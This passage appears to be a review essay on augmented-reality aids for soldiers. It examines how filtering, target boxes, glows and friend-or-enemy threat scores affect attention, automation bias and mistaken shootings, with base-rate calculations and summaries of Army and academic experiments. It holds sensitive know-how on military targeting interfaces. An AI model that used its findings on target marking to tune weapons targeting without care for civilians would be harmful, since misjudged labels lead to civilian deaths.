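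According to Jei and colleagues, 88% of participants did not notice the cues, which they count as an advantage because nobody found them annoying. It is a drawback for a soldier's control over a decision, because people who do not know that software is steering their attention cannot allow for its mistakes. Gaze is also an unreliable sign of noticing. The viewers of the superimposed videos were looking at both events in the same place but followed only one. A display that withholds a warning because the soldier is already looking at the right spot could leave out something the soldier has failed to see.

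Gaze can also determine what a display removes. In *FocusAdapt* (2026), 24 people arranged a room containing 16 irrelevant objects and assembled blocks among 13 irrelevant objects. In a second session, each person worked without five of the irrelevant objects they had looked at most. Because everyone did the reduced version second, practice could account for part of any improvement. The larger difficulty is that the experimenters knew which objects were irrelevant. On patrol, a soldier may look for a long time at something unrelated to the task because they are starting to suspect it, and a filter built on this rule would remove it from view.

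### Nothing to disagree with

When a display draws a box around a farmer, the soldier can look at him, see a hoe and reject the box. But if a filter leaves out a clinic, nothing on the display prompts the soldier to question the omission. Marks can also cause soldiers to miss unmarked targets, though those targets remain in view. A soldier can distrust filtering software in general and still not know where it is wrong.

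Wrongly hidden items take more effort to find than wrong marks. Suppose a display has drawn 10 marks, 2 of them wrong, and the soldier has time for 10 checks. Checking every mark can expose both errors. If a filter has instead hidden 200 items, 2 of which matter, a soldier who checks 10 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding even one that matters. The legal rule on doubt is also little help here, because an omission the soldier doesn't notice raises no doubt.

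Jari Korpi, a map researcher at Aalto University, similarly advises against automatically filtering maps used for analysis when individual items matter, even if the map is cluttered. Filtering may hide information the user needs and seriously mislead them.

Unaided soldiers also miss a lot. Viewers missed the woman with the umbrella even though no filter had removed her, and a soldier who stares at raw thermal images for an hour may overlook more than a good filter would hide. This is a fair reason to compare filtered displays with real human performance instead of perfect vision. But two soldiers without a filter will often miss different things, whereas two headsets with the same filter and settings may both hide the same clinic.

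### Making omissions visible

The simplest remedy is a key that restores the unfiltered view. Anduril's control for clearing the graphics partly does this, but at night the soldier sees a digital image, so the key would also have to undo any filtering of that image. The Navy users' spot checks suggest that experienced people will check a filter when checking is easy. But those users had dimmed symbols to remind them, and there seems to be no published trial of how often soldiers under fire would press such a key. Livingston and colleagues let users change the information range and preview the result on a map. Their military advisers preferred the map preview to adjusting the filter in the head-up view, but this does not show that anyone caught an omission.

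A display can also indicate that it has hidden something. Dimming does this automatically, and the Navy experiment supports it. Where objects have to disappear, the display could show a number, such as "37 hidden", but soldiers would probably stop reading a number that never reaches zero. They could act on a notice such as "clinic hidden, left". Neither kind of notice seems to have been tested on soldiers, and deciding how conspicuous to make it would be difficult. Jei and colleagues cite studies in which very conspicuous cues annoyed people or made them perform worse, but most of their own participants missed the subtle ones.

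Designers can sometimes reduce clutter without leaving anything out. Höllerer and colleagues show a view in which the labels for three buildings all sit on one of them. Their layout software moves and resizes labels so that each overlaps only its own building. Korpi suggests letting map symbols overlap slightly and moving only those that overlap heavily. On a headset, a label can be moved only a short distance before it appears to name the wrong building.

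For protected sites, the strongest remedy is a class of objects that the software may never filter. The Naval Research Laboratory built such a rule for enemy positions and bombs, and adding hospitals and schools to it would have kept the clinic on the display. The laboratory's military advisers also wanted to see restricted fire areas, where special limits on shooting apply, and a commander could draw one around the clinic. No experiment appears to have tested whether an always-show rule changes where soldiers shoot. Each added class brings back some of the clutter, so the list has to stay short. The rule also cannot show a clinic that nobody has entered in the database, such as one that opened last week in a private house.

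## Marking: how a box or glow redirects attention

Unlike a filter, which can hide a clinic, a mark leaves the whole scene in view. A soldier who sees a box around one gunman can still find a second whom the software missed, if he keeps looking. Experimenters have been testing whether people keep looking since the 1990s. They have consistently found that marks usually speed up the search for whatever the software marks correctly, but their results differ on how much else people then overlook.

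### From score to box

The number of marks a soldier sees depends on the cut-off, the score a candidate must pass to get a box. Suppose a camera pointed at the edge of a village shows five armed people, and the detector lists twelve candidates. The armed people score 0.95, 0.90, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.41. The other seven, which include a fence post and a woman with a rake, score 0.84, 0.66, 0.52, 0.47, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.22.

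| Cut-off | Marks drawn | Marks on armed people | False marks | Armed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.50 finds one more armed person and adds two false marks. Lowering it again to 0.25 finds the last armed person and adds three more false marks. As the cut-off falls, each additional person found tends to bring more false marks, because most low-scoring candidates are not targets.

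On video, scores also change from frame to frame as a figure turns or walks behind a branch. With a cut-off of 0.50, a man who scores 0.52, then 0.48, then 0.51 gets a box that blinks on and off, and blinking catches the eye whether or not the man matters. Engineers can steady the box by using a higher cut-off to show it and a lower one to keep it. The box may then stay for some time on a figure whose score is too low to trigger a new one.

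*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) mentions sensors in development that would let the operator adjust the cut-off for marking an object. A soldier who expects an ambush would have good reason to lower it and accept more false marks. Whether that is wise depends on how correct and false marks affect the rest of the search.

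### The target beside the marked one

The classic evidence that a correct mark can do harm comes from a University of Illinois study, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998). Sixteen people wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain. Eight were civilians, and eight were Army personnel from the university's officer-training programme and the National Guard. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, one per trial, while watching a bar on the display and pressing a button when it grew past a line. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow that was always accurate pointed towards the target and changed into a frame once the target came into view.

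In one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier but never marked by an arrow. The experimenters gave the device more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found the tanks and soldiers almost every time. They found the device 72% of the time when it lay near a soldier, who had no arrow, but only 53% of the time when it lay near a tank that had one.

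The benefit of the arrow is clearest for the mines, because only half of them had one. Participants found the marked mines much faster, but they eventually found about as many of the unmarked ones. The arrow saved time on the expected target but made participants less likely to detect the unexpected one.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the loss to cognitive tunnelling, in which attention narrows onto whatever the cue points at. Their comparison supports this less firmly than the two percentages suggest. Tanks always had an arrow and soldiers never did, so the objects near the device differed in appearance as well as in marking. Participants could also report only one object per trial, so an arrow that led them quickly to the tank ended the search sooner and left less time to come across the device. On a battlefield the result may be the same, because a soldier who has found a marked gunman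 may start shooting before noticing an unmarked one. But training soldiers to keep searching might help if the problem is stopping early, whereas narrowed attention may call for a different kind of mark.

The position of the mark also mattered. For half of the participants, the frame surrounded the target. For the others, it appeared at a fixed place on the display and meant only that the target was somewhere in view. Participants whose symbols were tied to the terrain found the device more often when it lay near a soldier. When it lay near a tank, the difference ran the same way but was not significant. But the same participants were less accurate at telling friend from foe, which they had to judge from the direction a tank or soldier faced. Yeh and colleagues had expected that a frame over a target might cover the details needed to identify it. That cannot fully explain the result, which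 also includes the soldiers, who had no frame. The risk of covering details is still a good reason to keep the lines of a box well clear of a person's hands.

Yeh and Wickens continued this work in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000). They asked 16 military participants to find camouflaged targets and examined how the reliability of the cues and the realism of the terrain affected attention and trust. Half of the participants steered through the terrain themselves.

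### Forty soldiers at a checkpoint

Two decades later, researchers at the US Army's Soldier Center and Tufts University tested whether a gentler mark would avoid the problem. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) cite a 2001 paper by Yeh and Wickens as part of the evidence that conspicuous cues draw people's attention away from unexpected targets. They also note that medical software that marks suspicious spots on scans can lead doctors to stop searching too early, especially when disease is rare.

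Soft highlighting replaces the hard-edged box with a blurred glow. In 2017 Kneusel and Mozer found that people searched images better with soft highlights than with hard ones. Several glows can overlap without cluttering the image with lines, and a designer could make a glow fainter or fuzzier when a detection is less certain. But researchers developed and tested such subtle cues in low-stakes searches, mostly on still images.

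Gardony and colleagues tested 41 male active-duty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets and analysed data from 40. Each soldier guarded a checkpoint while, in every trial, one uniformed figure appeared 50 or 100 metres away and walked towards him, reaching a red line after about 16 or 22 seconds. The soldier pressed one trigger to shoot the figure as an enemy or another to let him pass as a friend. The only clue was the figure's camouflage, in which either the friendly or the enemy design made up 100%, 65% or 51% of the pattern. Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 with no marks.

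About ten civilians were in view at any time, and the software falsely marked each one with a probability of one in three. The experimenters told the soldiers to expect this and to ignore the civilians. Meanwhile, another civilian might appear in one of four windows, 12 to 31 degrees from the centre of the view, and the soldier had to press a pad to report it. Half of the time, this person appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, so that the test would include moments when the soldier was concentrating.

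The marks made no clear difference to the soldiers' judgement. The soldiers were wrong about 6.6% of figures in a pure pattern, 12.2% of those in a 65% pattern and 50% of those in a 51% pattern, which is the error rate expected from guessing. Half of the figures were friends, but the soldiers called 58% of all figures enemies. They mistook 31% of the friends for enemies and 15% of the enemies for friends. This bias towards "enemy" did not depend on the marks, which did not show whose side a figure was on.

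Soldiers decided later with the box, answering when the figure was 25 metres away on average, compared with 27.7 metres without marks and 27.3 metres with the glow. At the speeds in the simulation, 2.7 metres takes less than a second to walk, and Gardony and colleagues call the difference between box and glow slight. If the effect is real, soldiers with the box let the figure get a little closer without making fewer mistakes. They didn't look at the figure sooner with either mark. Their first look came within a second on average in all conditions, probably because he could come from only four places.

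Soldiers with the glow spent more time looking at roads, buildings and sky, and less at the people and windows they were supposed to watch. They rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 without marks, while the box, at 38, did not differ significantly from either. Soldiers who were more frustrated with the glow tended to make more errors. Several soldiers complained of eye discomfort. Gardony and colleagues had drawn the glow as a grainy pattern to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and they suspect that it flickered as the figure moved. A smoother glow might do better, so the results are stronger evidence against this version than against soft highlighting in general.

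In the windows, soldiers reported 87.5% of the people who appeared, after an average of 1.33 seconds. They often noticed people from the corner of the eye, and responded 72% of the time even when they never looked straight at the person. Neither mark changed the overall rate or the speed. But with the glow, soldiers reported 90% of the people who appeared at a preset time and only 81% of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, a warning sign that Gardony and colleagues treat as tentative.

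The experiment did not test the errors most likely to be dangerous in a soldier's display. In every trial that used marks, the software marked the approaching figure, so the soldiers never had to find a target that it had missed. They also could not shoot a falsely marked civilian, because both triggers applied only to the approaching figure.

### Marks in the wrong place

A mark can also refer to a real target but appear to one side of it. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and communications, has run two experiments on this with soldiers, who steered a simulated thermal sensor with hand grips while watching a monitor. In both, a soldier had to find the one person with a rifle among unarmed people in a curved row. A symbol meant to appear above the target, and repeated on a ring that showed directions, was either accurate or off to one side by a fixed angle. At 300 metres,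 an error of 1 degree is about 5 metres and an error of 4 degrees is 21 metres, so in a crowd the symbol often appears over somebody else.

Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, tested 18 soldiers with symbol placement errors of 1 to 4 degrees at three ranges. At the longest range, an accurate symbol cut search time by about 60% compared with no symbol. A symbol 1 degree off still saved 30.6 seconds, and one 4 degrees off saved 23.2 seconds. Errors of 1 and 2 degrees caused no significant delay compared with the accurate symbol, but an error of 4 degrees added 8.4 seconds at the longest range. At the shortest range, no error made a significant difference.

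The later experiment, reported in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), also varied crowding, with gaps between neighbouring people ranging from 20 metres down to half a metre. The analysis used results from 29 soldiers. At the longest range and in the densest crowd, they took an average of 49 seconds without a symbol and 21 seconds with an accurate one. In the sparsest crowd, they took 30 and 16 seconds. Marks therefore helped most where the search was hardest, although the extra benefit in dense crowds was significant only for symbols that were accurate or 1 degree off.

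The sensor's zoom may explain this. At the longest range, soldiers had to zoom in to a picture 2.7 degrees wide to detect the target. If a soldier centres that picture on a symbol that is 1 degree off, the target is still in it, but if the symbol is 3 degrees off, the target is outside it and the soldier has to search to both sides. The acceptable error in a mark therefore depends on the optics the soldier uses to check it. In its 2018 pilot, which covered a narrower arc, the centre found that distant marks 4 degrees off were hardly better than no marks.

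In 2019, misplaced symbols hardly ever led soldiers to pick the wrong person. At every range, more than 99% of the choices they made within the 90-second limit were correct, and a choice counted as correct only if it passed within half a metre of the target. The soldiers used the symbol as a hint about where to look and then checked for the rifle themselves, which is encouraging for their share of the decision. The 2024 scores were also high, but they are weaker evidence that soldiers picked the right person, because Graybeal and colleagues accepted any choice within 1.35 degrees of the target. In the densest crowd at the longest range, about 94 people fitted into the zoomed picture.

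Checking was also fairly easy because nobody in the scenes carried a rake or crutch that could pass for a rifle, and nobody shot at the soldiers. Graybeal and colleagues warn that time pressure might make people rely more on the display. The centre has since run a comparable simulation of misplaced navigation waypoints, which send soldiers along the wrong path instead of pointing them at the wrong person.

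### Which error does more damage

A misplaced mark still narrows the search, while a false mark leads to something that is not a target. The Army's night-vision laboratory, now part of the C5ISR Center, compared the effects of false and missing marks. In the experiment by Monfort and colleagues, 140 students and online workers, not soldiers, clicked on every tank they could find in computer-drawn scenes of grassland, without a time limit. For one group the software left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it put a tank symbol above some houses. The share of correct results varied from 25% to 100%, and all participants also searched nine scenes without marks.

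False marks hurt performance far more than unmarked tanks did. Even a modest number of false marks made people miss more tanks than they missed with no marks at all, although the software had correctly marked every tank in those scenes. People also clicked on more things that were not tanks. Both effects grew with distance. When the software left tanks unmarked, people never did worse than they did without marks. Overall, the group with false marks was more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something else.

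Search time suggests why. As the software left more tanks unmarked, people compensated by searching longer. As it produced more false marks, they searched for less time, and Monfort and colleagues think they partly gave up. Yet both groups trusted the software about equally. People may therefore not notice how much false marks hurt their performance, so a soldier's opinion of a display is a weak guide to its safety.

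The design probably exaggerates the contrast between missing and false marks. Each level of reliability had 36 targets, a count that included falsely marked houses. At 25% reliability, the group with missing marks searched for 36 tanks, while the group with false marks saw 9 tanks and 27 marked houses. Real targets became rarer as false marks increased, and people searching for something rare tend to stop early even without bad marks. Other studies that Monfort and colleagues cite found the two errors about equally harmful. The group with missing marks also knew from a tutorial that their software would miss tanks, a warning that someone whose display has marked every enemy for a month doesn't have.

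Even with these reservations, the result weakens the case for a very low cut-off. That case assumes that soldiers can easily dismiss false marks, and these participants could not. In the village example, lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.25 found the last armed person but raised the number of false marks from three to six, leaving more than half of the boxes wrong. A soldier may still prefer this setting, because a missed gunman can kill him and a false mark seems merely annoying. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far soldiers can lower the cut-off, or training them in the effects of doing so.

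They also suggest that, if a detector is unreliable at long range, designers could have it mark only nearby targets while soldiers search the distance themselves. In the C5ISR Center's other experiments, marks helped most with distant targets, but every symbol belonged to a real target and no more than one appeared at a time. A correct mark saves the most time at long range, but soldiers are also least able to recognise a false one there. With a higher confidence cut-off for distant objects, the display would mark only those the detector was fairly sure about, which would keep some of the benefit.

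### Why the early and later results differ

Soldiers in the 2022 experiment did not overlook the person in the window, while participants in 1998 often overlooked the nuclear device. The most important reason is probably that the soldiers expected to see someone. The device appeared in one trial in ten, but a person appeared in a window in about 80% of trials, so watching the windows was a second task. Gardony and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that the person kept moving slightly, could appear in only four places and was never more than 31 degrees from the centre. Outside a headset, events can occur more than 60 degrees to the side.

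The two groups also differed in how much reason they had to trust the marks. The arrow in the 1998 study was always right, but only about a quarter of the marks in the 2022 study were, because three or four civilians in view usually had a false mark while the approaching figure had a correct one. Soldiers who learn this have little reason to let the marks guide their eyes, and Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that the false marks may have reduced trust and reliance. An army would be unlikely to buy such an inaccurate detector. If false marks kept the soldiers in this trial from overlooking things, soldiers with a better detector could start overlooking them again.

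A mark also has to draw attention to its target before it can draw attention away from anything else. The arrows in the 1998 study saved many seconds per mine. The boxes and glows in the 2022 study did not get soldiers to look at the figure any sooner, so it isn't surprising that they did not stop soldiers from looking at the windows. The C5ISR Center's symbols saved a great deal of time, but its scenes contained a single target and nothing else worth reporting, so they could not show whether a mark makes people miss other things.

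The later experiments therefore do not overturn the earlier one, although it was small and its comparison was imperfect. The concern has also persisted beyond the equipment of the 1990s. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied it again in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, using an augmented-reality headset whose cues were occasionally wrong. Their title shows that they still saw both the benefit and the danger.

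A closer test would give soldiers a head-worn display whose marks are nearly always right, and would occasionally place an unmarked gunman near a marked one. Until soldiers have done well in such a test, a unit would be prudent to assume that whoever follows the marks will notice less of everything else. One soldier in each pair could search with the marks switched off. He would find some targets more slowly, but the marks would not draw his attention away from the places his partner overlooks.

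## Labels: friend, enemy and threat scores

After a soldier spots a figure, someone still has to work out whose side it is on. The boxes and glows in the 2022 checkpoint experiment did not help soldiers do this because they did not show which side a figure was on. A label does, but a soldier who believes a false one may shoot a civilian or let an enemy approach.

### How often an "enemy" label is right

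Suppose that software with the same error rates as the detector in the earlier crowd example watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom only 10 are hostile instead of 40. It labels 90% of the hostile people "enemy" and wrongly gives the same label to 5% of everyone else. It therefore correctly labels 9 people and wrongly labels about 50 of the other 990. The share of "enemy" labels that are right is

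(0.90 × 10) / (0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 990) = 9 / 58.5, or about 15%.

Because this share depends on the base rate, meaning how common hostile people are, the same software performs very differently in different places:

| Hostile people per 1,000 | Correct "enemy" labels | Wrong "enemy" labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
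| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

If a manufacturer tests the software on a range where half of the figures are hostile, 95 labels in 100 will be right. Soldiers who learn to rely on it there will trust it far too much in the town, where a smaller share of people are hostile.

A numerical score has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a figure behind a wall, the display showed "enemy, 0.82". Suppose engineers had tested this score on images in which half of the people were hostile, and found that 82% of those who received it were hostile. In a town where 1 person in 100 is hostile, a person with the same score would have about a 4% chance of being hostile. The display would still show 0.82, because the software does not adjust the score for how common hostile people are in the town.

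The label is still useful because it raises the chance that a given person is hostile from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to look more closely. If the soldier then notices something that is ten times as common among hostile people as among others, and that the software has not already used, the chance rises to about 65%. This increase is the reason for demanding independent evidence. Of the roughly 940 people without a label, only 1 is hostile.

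Soldiers seldom judge people picked at random from a town. If shots have just come from a tree line, most of the people in it may be hostile, and an "enemy" label will usually be right. A soldier who knows about the shots can supply the base rate that the software lacks. A display that encourages soldiers to treat the label as final wastes this knowledge, which is the most useful thing they could add. The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and there is considerable doubt when a label is wrong five times out of six.

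### How a label enters the decision

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a model by Canadian military researchers of how a soldier judges whether somebody is hostile. Each piece of information raises or lowers the soldier's level of suspicion. For example, seeing a man with an AK-47 raises it, recognising him as an Afghan policeman lowers it, and coming under fire raises it again. Once suspicion passes a threshold, the soldier treats the man as a threat. Training, fatigue and fear can move the threshold, and expectations affect how suspicious the soldier is to begin with.

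An "enemy" label would be one more cue in this model, and its effect would depend on how certain the soldier believes it to be. But the label arrives early and directly classifies the person as an enemy, whereas the soldier has to interpret a uniform or a way of walking.

The researchers tested the model on 28 Canadian reservists, who patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When participants read before a block of trials that there was a general threat, they reported more enemies. They did not correctly identify significantly more of the real enemies, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, though this last effect was marginal. The warning seems to have made participants more suspicious without making them better at telling the groups apart. It covered the whole area, so a label on one person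 could have a stronger or weaker effect.

In a second Canadian experiment, participants tended to shoot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature that normally belonged to the enemy. Software trained on such features can make the same mistake. A label based on a visible rifle may therefore be wrong about the same people a soldier would misjudge, such as a shepherd with a gun.

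### Devices that recognise only friends

Armies were working on electronic labels long before the current headsets. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001) describes two systems that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target. If the right signal comes back, the target is a friend. In the infantry version that Bryant describes, a device on the soldier's rifle sends the signal, and a transponder on the other soldier's helmet returns one.

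A reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, because it comes from the friend's own equipment and doesn't depend on anyone's view of the target. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence of an enemy, since civilians don't reply either, nor do friends whose transponders have failed. Suppose a patrol faces 20 friendly soldiers, one of whom has a broken transponder, 5 enemies and 75 civilians. Of the 81 people who don't reply, only 5, or about 6%, are enemies. Labelling all 81 "no reply" would be accurate, but a display that turned every missing reply into a red "enemy" label would be wrong about 76 of them.

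Soldiers have trouble relying on such devices to the right degree. Researchers call it misuse when people rely on a machine too much, and disuse when they neglect one that could help them. Bryant summarises experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who used signal detection theory to tell the two apart. They compared how readily participants fired to how readily they should have fired, given the device's reliability.

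For example, a scenario might have 50 friends, 50 enemies and no civilians. If transponders fail for one friend in five, 10 friends and 50 enemies do not reply, so 83% of the silent figures are enemies. If transponders fail for half of the friends, the share is 67%. Participants should therefore demand more evidence before shooting at a silent figure when the device is less reliable. Those who shoot just as readily are relying on it too much.

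In the first experiment, participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the device was. They tended to trust it if they believed it was accurate and to use it if they trusted it, but their belief was often wrong. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. A second experiment varied how participants activated the device and how it gave its answer. These changes affected their trust in the device but generally not their reliance on it, so a soldier's stated trust does not dependably predict what the soldier will do.

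More recent research on pilots supports this. In a 2026 report, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that pilots' ratings of their own trust in automation did not predict how they used it, and that they complied with it more when their mental workload was higher. If infantry soldiers behave similarly, a label will influence them most when they are busiest.

Poor visibility also matters. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* tested a device of this kind on the M16A2 rifle. The device worked either 100% or 60% of the time, and the experimenters varied how clearly participants could see. Its "friend" signal was designed to prevent participants from shooting at friendly targets. The number of friendly targets they shot at depended on the device's reliability and on visibility, and the effect of each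 depended on the other. Neither factor significantly changed how many enemies participants missed, and using the device did not slow them down in practice.

### A live threat score at the checkpoint

The closest test of a label on a soldier's headset is *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), from the US Army's Soldier Center and Tufts University. The study reused the virtual checkpoint of the 2022 experiment and added a score for how likely the approaching figure was to be an enemy. The researchers recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. They dropped four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three because eye tracking suggested they were drowsy. They also discarded single blocks of trials from other drowsy soldiers, so not all 29 contributed to every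 comparison.

The soldiers again judged from the camouflage whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy, but the figure now started 50 or 75 metres away. In one block of trials, the soldier saw only a box around the figure. In another, a horizontal bar above the box filled as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In a third, a row of ten dots showed the same estimate rounded to the nearest tenth, so a score of 75% filled eight dots.

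The display conveyed uncertainty by redrawing the score ten times a second with varying estimates, which became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer. The idea comes from hypothetical outcome plots, which show a series of possible values instead of one value with an error bar. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which people judged uncertain quantities better from such animations than from error bars, which even experts often misread. They chose dots because many people find "8 out of 10" easier to understand than a percentage, and they expected the dots to work best.

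The score did not clearly change the overall error rate. Soldiers were wrong about 27% of the figures in a pure pattern, 30% of those in a 65% pattern and 48% of those in a 51% pattern. They were wrong about 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearby. But the score may have changed the kind of mistake they made about figures in a pure pattern. The table shows how often each answer was wrong, with the 95% intervals in brackets.

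| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friend" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% (1 to 22) | 34% (24 to 44) |
| Near, bar | 10% (2 to 22) | 27% (17 to 29) |
| Near, dots | 5% (0 to 14) | 28% (18 to 39) |
| Far, box only | 18% (6 to 34) | 38% (28 to 49) |
| Far, bar | 39% (printed as 1 to 22) | 39% (23 to 44) |
| Far, dots | 33% (20 to 47) | 37% (25 to 49) |

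With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy. They gave that answer less often and were usually right, while their "friend" answers were wrong more often. With the bar or the dots, they remained cautious about nearby figures but not about distant ones. About one in five figures they called an enemy was actually a friend with the box alone, compared with more than one in three with a score. Their "friend" answers were no more accurate with a score.

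Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see well and relied on the score when they could not. In this simulation, the score was least accurate when the figure was far away, which was also when soldiers were most inclined to follow it. Following it would be sensible if it were better than their eyesight at that range.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The estimate for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar at long range is 39%, but its interval runs from 1% to 22%, so one of the two must be a misprint. For the distant dots, the printed difference between the two kinds of answer has the wrong sign. The intervals are also very wide. With the box alone, the gap between the two error rates for distant figures was 19 percentage points, but its interval ran from 36 points to slightly below zero, so the caution that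 the score supposedly removed may not have existed in the first place. With the bar, the gap was zero, give or take about 19 points. The paper reports no direct test of whether the two gaps differ, and their intervals overlap by about half.

Gardony and colleagues attribute the soldiers' caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire, but this is somewhat doubtful because soldiers in the 2022 version leaned towards "enemy". The newer version awarded points on the screen and had a 0.5% chance that an enemy would shoot or a friend would vanish before the soldier answered. These changes, as well as training, may have affected which mistake soldiers preferred.

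The game elements made soldiers faster. The average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in 2022 to 3.3 seconds, and errors on pure patterns rose from 6.6% to 27%. Soldiers therefore usually answered long before the score had reached its most accurate stage. However, the recorded times are unreliable. Gardony and colleagues admit that a coding error added a variable delay of about one second for distant figures and none for nearby ones, so they left response times out of the analysis. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a threat score speeds up decisions, although faster decisions are one of the main reasons for wanting one.

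The software also put false boxes around some civilians but never gave them a score. The experiment therefore did not test what soldiers do when a civilian appears with eight of ten dots filled, which an army would want to know.

### Friend or enemy aircraft, in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a simpler task on a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI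 algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the adviser was well tested or the aircraft was hard to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice. Well-tested humans persuaded them more often than well-tested algorithms did, but among advisers still in testing, algorithms persuaded them more often.

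Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a middling level of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of an index combining the three measures, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. For armies, it would mean that a short introduction to a new display could make soldiers more inclined to follow it, and that only more thorough training would make them less so.

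Changing an answer does not by itself show automation bias, because the advice was right half of the time. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly on average, with clear pictures and no time limit, while guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to listen to almost any adviser, so these results are weak evidence of how someone who knows the aircraft well would respond.

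A follow-up with future officers partly fills this gap. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

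Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimated probability of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the difference was small among the comparable members of the public.

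Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that military education reduces the first error but not the second. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of easier trials in which they had advice from an algorithm. Only about half of those trials had correct advice, so the 229 "refusals" would be nearly nine-tenths of that half, even though most cadets could identify the aircraft unaided. Many of them had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change, in which case the 45% does not measure distrust. Kahn and colleagues note that staying with an answer may reflect confidence in it.

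The difference between the cadets and the public is still encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, and the study could not separate the effects of military training, education and selection.

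All of these participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, a protection that headsets do not normally provide. If the label appears with the figure, the soldier never forms an opinion without it. Designers could copy the experiment by holding back the label until the soldier has looked, or by showing it only on request. The delay might be unacceptable under fire, but a sentry watching a figure at 300 metres usually has a few seconds to spare.

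People have died both when operators trusted a wrong label and when they rejected a correct one. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, faults in the tracking and identification software of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation routinely left the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Advising soldiers simply to distrust labels would therefore be as bad as advising them to trust labels.

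### When showing uncertainty helps

Experiments only partly support the idea that a display should show how sure the software is. The most favourable result comes from the Canadian programme, where Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested different ways of showing participants how reliable a combat-identification device was. When the symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell, participants became better at telling friends from enemies. When the display combined reliability with the identification, rather than showing them separately, participants relied on the device more appropriately. A soldier in a hurry will probably not check a second symbol to find out whether to believe the first.

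Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found less benefit. They showed participants how confident an automated adviser was in each piece of advice. When confidence was low, participants relied on the adviser less. They rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, took longer to decide and reported a higher workload. The confidence information made no net difference to their results. Greater transparency about the advice, however, made their use of the adviser more accurate, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their workload.

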